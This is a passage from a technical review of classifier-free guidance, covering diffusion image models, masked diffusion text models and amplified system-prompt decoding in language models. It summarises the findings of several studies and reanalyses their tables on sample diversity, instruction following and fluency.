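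Song and Lai's measurements fit their explanation better for Stable Diffusion 2.1 than for the larger Stable Diffusion XL. In 2.1, average saturation rose from 0.32 at γ = 5 to 0.39 at γ = 15, but halving the guidance signal in the slow-changing regions kept it at 0.32. In XL, the same treatment at γ = 15 lowered saturation only from 0.39 to 0.37, so most of the excess there must have some other source.

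Ordinary language models have no exact counterpart to oversaturation. Softmax turns even extreme amplified logits into probabilities between zero and one, and the next input is still a token from the model's vocabulary. The nearest equivalent is the junk token in the earlier example, after which the model has to continue text unlike its training data.

### Why guided samples are narrower than the target

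Some loss of variety comes from the target distribution, which favours images that are strong evidence of the prompt, but guided samplers lose more than this. Sampling the target correctly would require reversing the process of adding noise to images drawn from it. Guidance instead combines the noisy versions of the prompted and unprompted distributions. Combining distributions after adding noise gives a different result from combining them before, so even perfect noise estimates lead to the wrong distribution.

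Bradley and Nakkiran worked out an example in which each "image" is a single number. The numbers follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero, with a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. They analysed two standard samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Their formulas give the following variances for the target and each sampler.

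| γ | Target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Without guidance, DDPM and DDIM both produce the target's variance. At γ = 10, DDPM produces a little over half of it and DDIM about one hundredth. The example exaggerates the gap between the samplers. Bradley and Nakkiran say the two tend to behave alike in practice, and they leave the reason open.

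Bradley and Nakkiran also found that each step of guided DDPM is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the prompt, followed by a correction that moves the sample towards a sharpened distribution and adds a little noise. The strength of the sharpening is 2γ − 1, or 5 at γ = 3. When they varied the number of corrections and the sharpening separately in Stable Diffusion XL, more corrections per step tended to improve image quality, and more sharpening tended to improve the match with the prompt. With enough corrections, some images were good at γ = 1. Part of the quality that people credit to guidance may therefore come from repeated correction rather than from exaggerating the prompt.

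*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) shows that raising the guidance strength can move the samples even when the target distribution stays the same. The paper considers two classes of data that do not overlap, such as numbers in two separate intervals. Every point in the right-hand interval is equally conclusive evidence of its class, so raising the strength should have no effect. The paper proves that strong guidance nevertheless drives almost all samples to the outer edge of the interval, as far as possible from the other class. Ho and Salimans had illustrated a similar drift with three overlapping Gaussians, but there the target itself also moves, because points far from the other classes are better evidence of the label.

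The drift comes from the noisy early steps. Noise makes the two classes overlap, so the unprompted estimate pulls the sample partly towards the other class, and guidance turns that pull into a push away from the other class. The sample moves past the far edge of its own class and, as the noise clears, returns only as far as that edge. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a similar push in the older method that guides with a separate classifier. Stronger guidance bent the sampling paths further from the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

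The overshoot also explains how strong guidance can distort images. While a sample is beyond the edge, the sampler relies on noise estimates in a region where training data are scarce. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small average error there keeps the sample from returning. In these cases, strong enough guidance leaves nearly all samples outside the data, and more precise arithmetic would not prevent this. They suggest using the strongest guidance at which samples do not yet overshoot and return.

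### Collapse towards the image grown from zero noise

These analyses assume that the unprompted distribution is more detailed than the prompted one, because it contains every class and the prompt selects one of them. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) think the reverse is true of real image models, whose unprompted samples are poor. They mapped the visual features of generated ImageNet images and found that images made with a class label formed more distinct and complex groups than images made without one and then sorted by a classifier.

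They therefore model the prompted distribution as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each kind of image, or mode. For a prompt about a fox, the modes might be foxes facing left and foxes facing right. All the modes are equally far from a common centre. The unprompted distribution is a single Gaussian at that centre, with the same spread as each mode.

This choice makes it possible to solve the guided distribution exactly. If the centre is at zero, the unprompted estimate adds no movement, so guidance makes the prompted movement γ times as strong. This stronger movement would sample exactly from another mixture, with modes γ times as far out and variances γ times as large, if the variance of the starting noise were also γ times as large. But the program uses ordinary noise, so its starting points are too close to zero.

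In this model, guidance thus magnifies whatever distinguishes each mode from the centre and concentrates the samples around the sample that starting noise of exactly zero would produce. The formula multiplies the magnified mixture's density by a weight proportional to exp[−(γ − 1)d² / 2γ], where *d* is the distance from zero to the starting noise, measured in standard deviations of ordinary starting noise.

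Their one-dimensional case shows both effects. The prompted distribution has two equal modes with means of −3 and 3, the unprompted one has a mean of 0, and every variance is 1. The table gives values for the right-hand mode, calculated from their formula, and the left-hand mode is its mirror image.

| γ | Centre of the magnified mode | Median of the samples | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
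| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 25.6 to 28.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.7 | 52.9 to 56.3 |

At γ = 20, the samples lie about 18 times as far from zero as they should, but they fall short of the magnified centre because the concentration pulls them inwards. Their spread grows only about two and a half times, so they are much more alike relative to their distance from zero. Each mode keeps half the samples at every guidance strength.

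That even split depends on the symmetry of the example. If one mode holds 60% of the samples at γ = 1, the zero-noise sample falls in that mode. Extending the calculation to this case gives the larger mode 67% at γ = 3, 79% at γ = 10 and 87% at γ = 20.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, in their model, guided samples cannot collapse to a single point, however strong the guidance. Two samples always end up at least as far apart, measured against the spread of a mode, as their starting noises were. Rare modes can still fade, and in the uneven example the smaller mode's share keeps falling towards zero as γ increases. Ho and Salimans had warned that a loss of variety could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented, and the smaller mode's falling share shows how that could happen.

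Pfrommer and colleagues tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer text-to-image model FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, and ImageNet models they trained themselves. They generated 10,000 images per prompt or class at each strength, reusing the same starting noises, and sorted the images made at γ = 1 into clusters to stand for the modes. As γ rose, the images in each cluster moved outwards along the line from the unprompted average to the cluster's average at γ = 12, with no net movement along random directions. Some outward movement was inevitable because the line ends at the average for γ = 12. The shape of the clusters is better evidence, because strong guidance left them skewed towards the centre, as the formula predicts, even after the researchers removed differences in average and spread.

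They also tested which mode becomes more common as guidance increases. They removed only the coarse structure of the starting noise, because the networks never trained on noise of exactly zero and produce flat or striped images from it. The resulting images had plain, centred compositions. For FLUX, they chose prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right, generated 512 images at each guidance strength, and had a vision-language model label them. The outcome shown in the images made from the altered noise became more common as γ rose to 12, but some images still showed the other outcome. The clearest published curves come from the five prompts with the largest increases, so they don't show how strong the effect usually is.

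Guidance moves samples away from the reference in both analyses, even though Chidambaram and colleagues found samples at the outer edge and Pfrommer and colleagues found an inward skew. The skew is inward only relative to the magnified modes, and at γ = 3 the samples still lie near 8 instead of 3. The two results depend on different assumptions about the unprompted distribution, and neither covers every real model. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that an unprompted distribution should be broader than a single mode and that their formula assumes a network without errors. They add that the formula may stop applying if unprompted generation improves.

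That last condition matters for text because a language model still writes fluent and varied prose without its instruction. A single blurred Gaussian is therefore a poor match for it. The closer parallel is contrastive decoding against a much smaller model, which is a cruder version of the larger one.

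## Do the same failures appear in diffusion models that write text?

Diffusion models that write text are a closer comparison for ordinary language models than image generators are. Like image generators, they build up the whole output over many steps, but most of them choose from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, as ordinary language models do. Too much guidance makes their writing less fluent, and in a small paraphrasing model it also made the outputs more alike. That model works with continuous values, and its predictions went outside the valid range, much as pixel values do in oversaturated images.

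### How masked diffusion works

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model. During training, LLaDA learns to predict the hidden, or masked, tokens in a text from the visible ones. The share of tokens masked varies randomly from none to all. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. At each step, it predicts all the masked tokens at once and keeps some of the predictions. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) describes a common setup for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. In this setup, the model keeps its most confident predictions and completes the answer in blocks from left to right.

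Guidance applies the amplification rule at each masked position. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) describes one established method, which computes the reference prediction with the whole prompt replaced by masks. This removes the user's request as well as any instruction about how to answer it, so guidance amplifies both rather than the instruction alone.

Schiff and colleagues normalise the amplified probabilities separately at each position, so if the program reveals two tokens in the same step, it chooses each independently of the other. They also point out that a masked model cannot change a token once it is visible, and argue that this makes the model harder to guide than one that starts from random tokens and can replace them repeatedly. Ordinary language models also cannot change a token once they have produced it.

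### What guided masked diffusion samples from

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) derives the guided distribution for texts of one and two tokens, assuming perfect predictions and infinitely small steps. Guidance samples exactly from the target distribution when the text has one token, but generally not when it has two.

Their formula gives a different result from left-to-right decoding in the earlier two-token example, where the instruction affects the second token only if the first is A. At γ = 2, 62% of texts in the target distribution start with A, compared with 50% from a left-to-right decoder. Guided masked diffusion gives 58%, because it can fill either position first. When it fills the first position first, it chooses A half the time, like the left-to-right decoder. When it fills the second position first, it usually picks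 x, which makes A more likely, and 65% of the texts start with A, which is above the target.

He, Rojas and Tao also studied data from several classes, where the prompt selects one class. When each sample is a single token, guidance moves probability away from tokens that the selected class shares with other classes, and keeps the proportions among the rest. If the classes share no tokens, guidance has no effect at any strength. But in the continuous case that Chidambaram and colleagues studied, strong guidance still moved the samples.

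Guidance can distort the results for two-token texts even if no complete text belongs to two classes. Suppose an instruction to approve a request produces "green light" and "go ahead" equally often, while the reference produces "green light", "go ahead", "green tea" and "street light" a quarter of the time each. The two approvals are equally good evidence of the instruction, so the target keeps each at 50% at any strength. But "green light" falls to 33% at γ = 2 and 6% at γ = 5 under the guided distribution, because "green" also occurs in "green tea" and "light" in "street light". An ordinary amplified decoder gives the same percentages. Guidance applied to single tokens favours words that are distinctive on their own, and can almost eliminate a good answer made of common words.

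Guidance strength also affects how fast the masks disappear. In the standard formulation, guidance multiplies the rate at which a position fills by Z, the total that normalises the amplified probabilities. In the earlier safety example, Z is 2.21 at γ = 2 but about 102 at γ = 3. If the masks would otherwise disappear at a steady rate, that position would have an 87% chance of filling in the first 2% of the process at γ = 3. A real program runs in discrete steps, so it would reveal many tokens in the same step, before any of them could influence the others.

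*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* corrects this by dividing the rate by Z. With a simplified sampler, the change raised LLaDA's scores on mathematics problems at every guidance strength tested. It also helped a model that generates ImageNet pictures from tokens. Stronger guidance lowered the pictures' precision, a measure of realism, under two older methods. The corrected method improved precision at moderate strengths, though all three methods got worse at high strengths. Some of the damage therefore came from the simulation. A program that reveals a fixed number of tokens per step should avoid this problem.

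The same paper analyzes guidance whose strength changes during generation. For two tokens, the resulting distribution is a mixture whose shape depends more on the strength used later. The paper therefore recommends starting with weak guidance and strengthening it later. On ImageNet, increasing the strength during generation improved FID, and decreasing it made FID worse.

### A small model that paraphrases questions

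Buzzard (2025) measured variety directly in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*. The study's model represents each token as a vector, removes noise from the vectors as an image model does with pixels, and then converts each vector to the nearest token. It does not use masks. Buzzard trained it for three hours to paraphrase questions from Quora.

Buzzard measured quality with BLEU, the overlap between a paraphrase and a human-written one, and variety with self-BLEU, the overlap among five outputs for the same question. A higher self-BLEU means less variety. Raising γ from 0.75 to 1 increased BLEU from 25.8 to 28.9 and self-BLEU from 44 to 55. BLEU peaked at about γ = 2.5 and then fell. At that peak, three of five paraphrases of a question about a lost Gmail password were identical, while all five differed at γ = 1.

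The trade-off between quality and diversity became worse when Buzzard converted predictions to the nearest token at every step, which improves quality by itself. Raising γ from 1 to 3 then improved BLEU only from 34.2 to 34.8, while self-BLEU rose from 78 to 89, which means the outputs became more alike.

Buzzard also measured how far the guided predictions were from the nearest real token. Towards the end of generation, the predictions with and without the prompt are often close to the same token, so the difference between them is mostly error. Guidance amplifies that error and moves the prediction away from every token in the vocabulary. At a constant γ = 2.5, the distance stayed relatively high to the end, but reducing γ step by step brought it down to the level of the unguided model. Converting both predictions to real tokens before applying guidance worked better than converting the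 result afterwards.

The model was weak even without guidance, producing questions such as "how do i a good science engineer?", and Buzzard gave it the length of the correct answer. The scores are therefore little evidence about larger models, but the drift away from real tokens comes from working with continuous vectors, not from the model's size.

### Which prompts benefit, and from how much guidance

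Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, tested LLaDA-Instruct on 13 subtasks whose results a program can check, such as including certain words, avoiding commas or writing to a given length. Each subtask had 200 prompts. For each prompt, they generated 24 answers of 64 tokens at each of nine strengths from γ = 1 to γ = 5.

They sorted the prompts by how success changed with strength:

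- 62% needed guidance, meaning that success rose by more than ten points at the best strength.
- 23% already succeeded at least 80% of the time without guidance, and guidance made little difference.
- 9% were harmed, losing more than ten points at γ = 5 without a comparable gain at a lower strength.
- 4% failed at every strength, with at most one success in 24.

The remaining 2% fitted none of these patterns. Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, gave nearly the same proportions.

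The first figure is probably too high. With only 24 answers per strength, the best of eight guided results will often beat the unguided one by luck. A prompt that succeeded half the time regardless of strength would have about a 63% chance of being counted among those that "need" guidance. The averages over whole subtasks are more reliable and also show large gains.

For seven subtasks, Zhou and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when another model, here GPT-2, predicts a text better. Lower perplexity roughly indicates more fluent text.

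| Requirement | Success (%) at γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 | Perplexity at γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include 3 given words | 69 | 86 | 84 | 77 | 43 | 32 | 45 | 124 |
| Include 4 given words | 53 | 78 | 74 | 72 | 43 | 35 | 52 | 128 |
| Include 5 given words | 32 | 65 | 62 | 60 | 38 | 30 | 50 | 110 |
| Include 10 given words | 38 | 64 | 73 | 63 | 40 | 32 | 51 | 128 |
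| Length | 33 | 88 | 81 | 57 | 255 | 121 | 257 | 1,364 |
| Sentiment | 59 | 67 | 64 | 58 | 84 | 31 | 53 | 132 |
| Several requirements | 60 | 80 | 87 | 79 | 75 | 35 | 55 | 130 |

Most of the gain in success comes by γ = 1.5, where perplexity is also lowest on all seven subtasks. At γ = 5, perplexity is 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, while success is usually below its peak but still above the unguided level. Checking only whether the answers met the requirement could therefore miss most of the damage. The lower perplexity at γ = 1.5 may not mean better text, because bland or repetitive text also has low perplexity.

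No single guidance strength was best for every requirement. Eight of the 13 subtasks did best at γ = 1.5 or 2, but success at avoiding commas rose from 49% without guidance to 89% at γ = 4.5. On one of the hardest subtasks, success rose from 8% to 14% at γ = 2 but fell to zero at γ = 3.5 and above. The best strength can also depend on the material in the prompt. The method in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), which sets LLaDA's guidance automatically, used more guidance when a retrieved document contained the answer.

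### Guidance matters most near the start

Zhou and colleagues tested how long guidance stays useful by switching it off partway. For each prompt, they saved the partial text from one guided run at seven points, from 5% to 60% of the way through. They then completed each partial text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without, and looked for the earliest point from which it was safe to switch guidance off.

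The typical point at which guidance could safely be switched off came between 16% and 42% of the way through generation, depending on the subtask, when more than half of the text was usually still masked. Switching it off then lowered success by at most 2.4 points on any subtask. On sentiment, success rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance was doing harm there. Switching off early also lowered perplexity on 11 of the 12 subtasks that allowed a comparison.

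These averages include prompts for which the researchers found no safe point and kept guidance on throughout. When only the prompts where guidance stopped early are counted, five of the 12 subtasks missed the planned margin of three points. In new runs of all 2,600 prompts, stopping guidance at the recorded points gave 69% success, against 72% with constant guidance. The best moment to stop guidance therefore seems to vary somewhat between runs of the same prompt.

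The early steps matter partly because revealed tokens are permanent. When Zhou and colleagues took failing answers, masked three of the revealed tokens again and resumed guided generation, the success rate rose from 23% to about 40%. How they chose the three tokens made little difference.

The advice to guide weakly at first and strongly later does not fit these results. That advice is based on a two-token analysis and on measurements of how closely sets of images resemble photographs. Zhou and colleagues measured whether a text met a stated requirement, so their evidence is more relevant to instructions, although they did not test guidance that starts late.

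### When a small push helps

Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition for a single guided step to help. For each possible next token, let *q* be the probability that the finished text will succeed if the program adds that token and continues without guidance. Let δ be the token's instructed logit minus its reference logit, which is the difference that guidance scales. When γ is only slightly above 1,

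change in probability of success ≈ (γ − 1) × Cov(δ, *q*)

The covariance, Cov, is calculated using the model's ordinary probabilities. It is positive if tokens with a higher δ also tend to have a higher *q*, so a small push helps only if the tokens it favours tend to lead to success.

The covariance equals ρ × σ(δ) × σ(*q*), where ρ is the correlation between δ and *q*, and σ measures how much each varies from token to token. Guidance changes nothing if δ is the same for every token. If *q* is the same for every token, guidance may change the wording but not the chance of success. If ρ is negative, guidance makes success less likely.

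The three-token safety example shows why amplification can help at first and then do harm. Suppose the model eventually refuses in 20% of answers that begin with "Sure", 90% of those that begin with "Sorry", and none that begin with the junk token. Without amplification, it refuses 47% of the time. The covariance is 0.14, so a small increase in γ helps, and refusals rise to 51% at γ = 1.5. But they fall to 35% at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 3. The junk token has the highest δ and the lowest *q*, but at γ = 1 it is too rare to affect the covariance much. As γ rises, the token becomes common and the covariance turns negative. Zhou and colleagues show that the covariance gives the effect of a small further increase at any value of γ, provided it is computed with the amplified probabilities.

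This derivation assumes only that guidance reweights the model's options for the next step. It doesn't depend on masks, so it also applies to an ordinary amplified decoder.

However, the condition does not explain all of the benefit of guidance. Among prompts that depended on guidance, Zhou and colleagues found no step where it measurably helped in 97% of the length prompts, 82% of the sentiment prompts and 52% of the prompts about including words. When they guided only the helpful steps they had detected, they recovered about 18% of the gain on the word tasks, and they do not explain how the rest arises.

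### What should carry over to ordinary language models

The failures of guided image models have different causes, and only some of those causes exist in an ordinary language model.

| Failure under strong guidance | What it requires | Prediction for ordinary language models |
|---|---|---|
| Samples become alike | Reweighting of the options | Repeated answers to a prompt become alike, and less common answers fade |
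| Distinctive features become exaggerated | Reweighting of the options | Tone, length and stock phrases go further than the instruction asked |
| Values leave the valid range | Continuous values | No direct equivalent, but implausible tokens may become likely |
| Small pushes add up | Values that later steps can keep adjusting | Less build-up, because each token is final |
| Sampling steps distort the distribution | Simulation of a gradual process | No equivalent, although the missing factors in token-by-token decoding remain |

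Evidence from ordinary models can separate the first two predictions from the third. Similar answers and exaggerated features should appear even when every token is plausible, as in the "green light" example, so a plausibility threshold should do little to prevent them. Nonsense should appear fairly suddenly as strength increases, and a threshold should remove most of it. If a threshold removes the nonsense but the answers remain alike, the two problems are separate in text, just as garish colours and lost variety are in images.

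The timing of the effect can also be tested. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the model will usually continue refusing under both prompts, so there is little difference to amplify. Amplification should therefore increase compliance mainly when applied to the first few words of a refusal. Amplifying later words should add little compliance and could still make the text less fluent. An instruction that applies throughout an answer, such as one to avoid commas, should need amplification for longer.

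## How much better do models follow amplified instructions?

Amplification usually makes models follow instructions better, but the size of the gain depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the kind of instruction. For rules and checkable requirements, the gain ranges from zero to about 15 percentage points. Most of it comes at strengths below γ = 2, and higher strengths often undo it. For instructions that go against a model's training, the change in behaviour can be several times larger. Amplification adds little to a model already trained to follow its system prompt.

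### An early test with human judges

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested amplification on GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot. They combined 25 system prompts, such as the one asking for a "sad response", with 46 user requests. For each of 1,740 combinations, the chatbot wrote one answer without amplification and one at a strength drawn at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers who didn't know which answer was which chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better followed the user's request.

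The study collected 611 votes from 71 people. Amplification did best at γ = 3, where voters preferred the amplified answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's request. Relevance began to fall at γ = 4.

If the votes were spread evenly over the six strengths, each strength received about 100, and the margin of error is about 8 points on the 75% and 10 points on the 52%. With those margins, the preference is clear, but the study could have missed a moderate loss of relevance at γ = 3. The votes also don't measure how many answers followed the instruction.

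One published example shows what the voters may have been responding to. The system prompt asked for enthusiasm, and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary decoding gave a sober summary. At γ = 5, the chatbot began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and described the company as "essentially hacking people's brains". The amplified answer has the requested tone, but the tone also affected how it described the facts.

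### Rules in system prompts

Mu and colleagues replaced preferences with pass-or-fail tests. They ran amplification on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at strengths from 1 to 2, with the plausibility threshold at one tenth. They used five benchmarks:

- The handwritten set has 239 requests that either fit or conflict with realistic system prompts. About half of the cases add a list of banned words.
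- The distractor set has 504 conversations that contain 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as translation, to draw the model away from its system prompt.
- System-Rules tests simple security tasks and children's games in which the user tries to make the model break the rules.
- TensorTrust uses attacks and defences from an online game. The model has to guard an access code and still accept the right one.
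- System-IFEval puts checkable requirements, such as a length limit, in the system prompt and the task itself in the user's message.

GPT-4o judged the first two sets and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 134 answers.

Mu and colleagues also tested a version of the model that they had trained further. They fine-tuned it on examples of assistants following system prompts, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of tests each version passed. The paper reports two unlabelled sets of results for System-Rules, presumably one for each of the two reference prompts it describes: no system prompt, and the same system prompt without its rules.

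| Benchmark | Original model, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Further trained, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| System-Rules, set 1 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| System-Rules, set 2 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
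| System-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The original model improved clearly on the distractors and System-IFEval, where the confidence intervals with and without amplification do not overlap. Much of this gain came at very low strengths, with about nine points on each by γ = 1.2. The smaller gains on TensorTrust and the handwritten set are less certain, and the model's score on System-Rules barely changed.

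The paper's summary table makes the gains look larger because it uses the best strength for each benchmark and compares the result with a different set of baseline scores, most of which are lower. In the table, the System-Rules score rises from 54.9% to 64.0%, a gain of 9.1 points. The best result is only 1.7 points above the baseline from the same series of runs.

Mu and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of benchmark, which may explain this pattern. The distractors mainly require the model to find a relevant instruction early in a long text and ignore everything else, while System-Rules and TensorTrust require it to choose between conflicting instructions. They used this distinction to explain why OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had its largest advantage over GPT-4o on the distractors, but it also fits amplification fairly well. At its best, the amplified 8B model passed 78.8% of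 the distractor tests, compared with 54.6% for GPT-4o and 81.5% for o3-mini. On System-Rules, it scored 64.0%, far below GPT-4o's 91.7% and o3-mini's 93.5%.

Amplification also did better than asking the model to check and edit its own answer, which takes a second round of generation. Self-checking raised the distractor score by 7.9 points and System-IFEval by 4.2, but lowered System-Rules and TensorTrust by about four points each.

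### Why further training leaves little to gain

Amplification raised the further-trained model's score by at most 2.6 points on any benchmark. Even without amplification, that model beat the original model's best amplified score on all five benchmarks, while using only one pass per token. A developer who can do the further training therefore has little reason to amplify as well, at least for instructions like these.

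Mu and colleagues find it surprising that amplification works, because models usually perform best under conditions like those of their training, and training includes nothing like amplified decoding. They suggest that amplification strengthens a mechanism the model already has for obeying system prompts.

The amplification rule supports part of this reading, because it can only scale an effect that the instruction already has on the model's predictions. Suppose the model can begin an answer in two ways, one that obeys the instruction and one that ignores it, and would obey 20% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction raises that rate to 40%, amplification at γ = 2 raises it to 64%. If the instruction raises the rate to 95%, amplification can add less than five points. If the instruction has no effect, the rate stays at 20% at any amplification strength.

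The further-trained model probably has more cases of the last two kinds. It still fails a third of the handwritten tests, and amplification doesn't help with those failures. In many of them, the instruction may not move the predictions in a useful direction. Banned words are a likely example. Listing a word in the prompt can make the model more likely to use it, and amplification would strengthen that effect along with the ban.

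Preference training may also have produced much of the same improvement as amplification. Mu and colleagues note that both methods use negative examples. Their training pairs matched GPT-4o's answers with those of a weaker model that often ignored the system prompt, and amplification similarly contrasts two prompts. They suggest that negative examples work well here because the rules have clear right and wrong answers.

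### Checkable requirements across five models

Dong and colleagues tested more models and a wider range of instructions in January 2026. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at γ = 1, 2 and 3, always choosing the most likely token. They used a default assistant prompt as the reference and no plausibility threshold.

One of their five tasks, IFEval, tests instructions a helpful assistant would readily follow, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. GPT-4o split each test into a system prompt with the requirements and a user message with the task. The table gives accuracy under the stricter of the benchmark's two scoring methods.

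| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 |

All five models improved at γ = 2, by an average of 3.1 points, although the average given in the paper's text is 5.2. At γ = 3, every model except Llama scored 2.7 to 5.9 points lower than without amplification. Llama had the second-highest starting score and by far the largest gain, contrary to the text's claim that models with lower starting scores gained most.

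Llama-3.1-8B gained about 8.5 points at γ = 2, both in this study and on Mu and colleagues' version of the benchmark with a different reference prompt. The effect on this model therefore looks reliable, but it may not generalize to other models. The other four gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points, and any one of those gains could be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt may account for some of this difference. Dong and colleagues tested five paraphrases of the requirements, apparently on Qwen-2.5-7B. Accuracy varied by about seven points between paraphrases without amplification, but by less than four at γ = 2, from 65.0% to 68.6%. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 11.6 points and averaged 6.0, though the paper's text gives a range of 5.4 to 7.2. The paraphrase that scored lowest without amplification scored highest with it.

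The smallest gain came from the wording whose scores match those in the main results. Qwen-2.5-7B would have gained at least 4.4 points with any of the other four. This may be because the wording with the smallest gain states only the requirements, while the other four first describe the model as an assistant, as the reference prompt does. When only the reference prompt describes an assistant, amplification also pushes the model away from behaving like one. Developers can avoid this by giving both prompts the same opening.

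### Instructions that go against a model's training

Dong and colleagues' other four tasks test behaviour that assistant training discourages: refusing questions outside a given field, adopting a persona's opinions, posing as a weak student and writing like a child. For these tasks, the best strength was usually between γ = 2 and 3, compared with 1.5 to 2 for IFEval. On the persona test, all five models moved further towards the requested opinions at γ = 3 than at γ = 2. Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of off-topic questions at γ = 2, up from 18% without amplification, but it also refused more on-topic ones.

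Such instructions may need more strength because the odds of obeying them start lower. If the odds are 1 to 4 under the reference prompt and the instruction triples them, amplification multiplies them by 3^γ. The model becomes more likely to obey than not once 3^γ exceeds 4, at about γ = 1.3. If the odds start at 1 to 20, this takes about γ = 2.7.

However, some of these tasks hide the damage that strong amplification does. When researchers asked Qwen-2.5-14B to answer as a weak mathematics student, it solved 91% of the problems at γ = 1 but only 11% at γ = 3. A model that had become worse at mathematics would get the same credit for following the instruction, and accuracy also fell when the prompt asked for a strong student. On IFEval, by contrast, incoherent text tends to fail the checks. The best strength may therefore be higher on these tasks partly because their tests are more forgiving.

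The writing task shows that amplification can also go too far. Dong and colleagues asked for essays in the style of people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25 and estimated the US school grade needed to read them. The target for age 6 was grade 2. With one version of the prompt, Qwen-2.5-14B wrote at grade 7.7 when γ = 1 and grade 6.3 when γ = 3, which is closer to the target but still far too advanced.

For the 18-year-old, the target was grade 12. With one of the two prompts for this age, three of the five models came within 0.3 grades of the target without amplification, but at γ = 2 their essays were 1.6 to 3.3 grades too simple. Amplification exaggerated the difference between a student and the default assistant even where the ordinary prompt had already produced the right level. This matches the prediction, based on diffusion models, that amplified features would go further than the instruction specified.

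*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) amplified system prompts that describe the values and preferences an answer should reflect. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5. The best strength, γ = 3, raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 3.25 to 3.68, and the score fell slightly at γ = 4. The decoder considered only the ten tokens that were most likely before amplification. This excludes most junk tokens and may explain why the model tolerated stronger amplification. The full SyRuP method adds a separately trained scoring component and reached 3.95.

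In the same study, putting asterisks around the system prompt raised the score to 3.56, almost three quarters of the gain from amplification, with no extra computation. But the asterisks also lowered this model's accuracy on IFEval from 31.5% to 28.4%, so they are not a general substitute for amplification.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests judge a single answer, whereas a system prompt has to work throughout a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-70B-chat talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the system prompt. Without any intervention, the model gradually stopped following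 its own instruction and even began to adopt its partner's.

The researchers compared amplification with two other remedies: repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and their own method, split-softmax. All three can harm the model's other abilities, so they asked it questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in the middle of the conversations. Accuracy fell as they strengthened each method, so they compared the methods at settings that caused about the same loss on MMLU.

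On this basis, amplification worked very well in the first round but became less effective as the conversation went on. Repeating the system prompt worked best in later rounds, though it takes up context space. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds and stayed effective longer than amplification. The comparison used only five system prompts, in all twenty ordered pairs, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

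The fading may occur because the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation continues. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Li and colleagues found that in a smaller Llama 2 model, the share going to the system prompt dropped each time the other speaker took a turn. If the system prompt affects the predictions less, amplification has a smaller effect to strengthen. At γ = 2, amplification squares the factor by which an instruction multiplies the odds of obeying. A factor of 8 in the first round becomes 64, but if the factor later shrinks to 1.5, amplification raises it to only 2.25.

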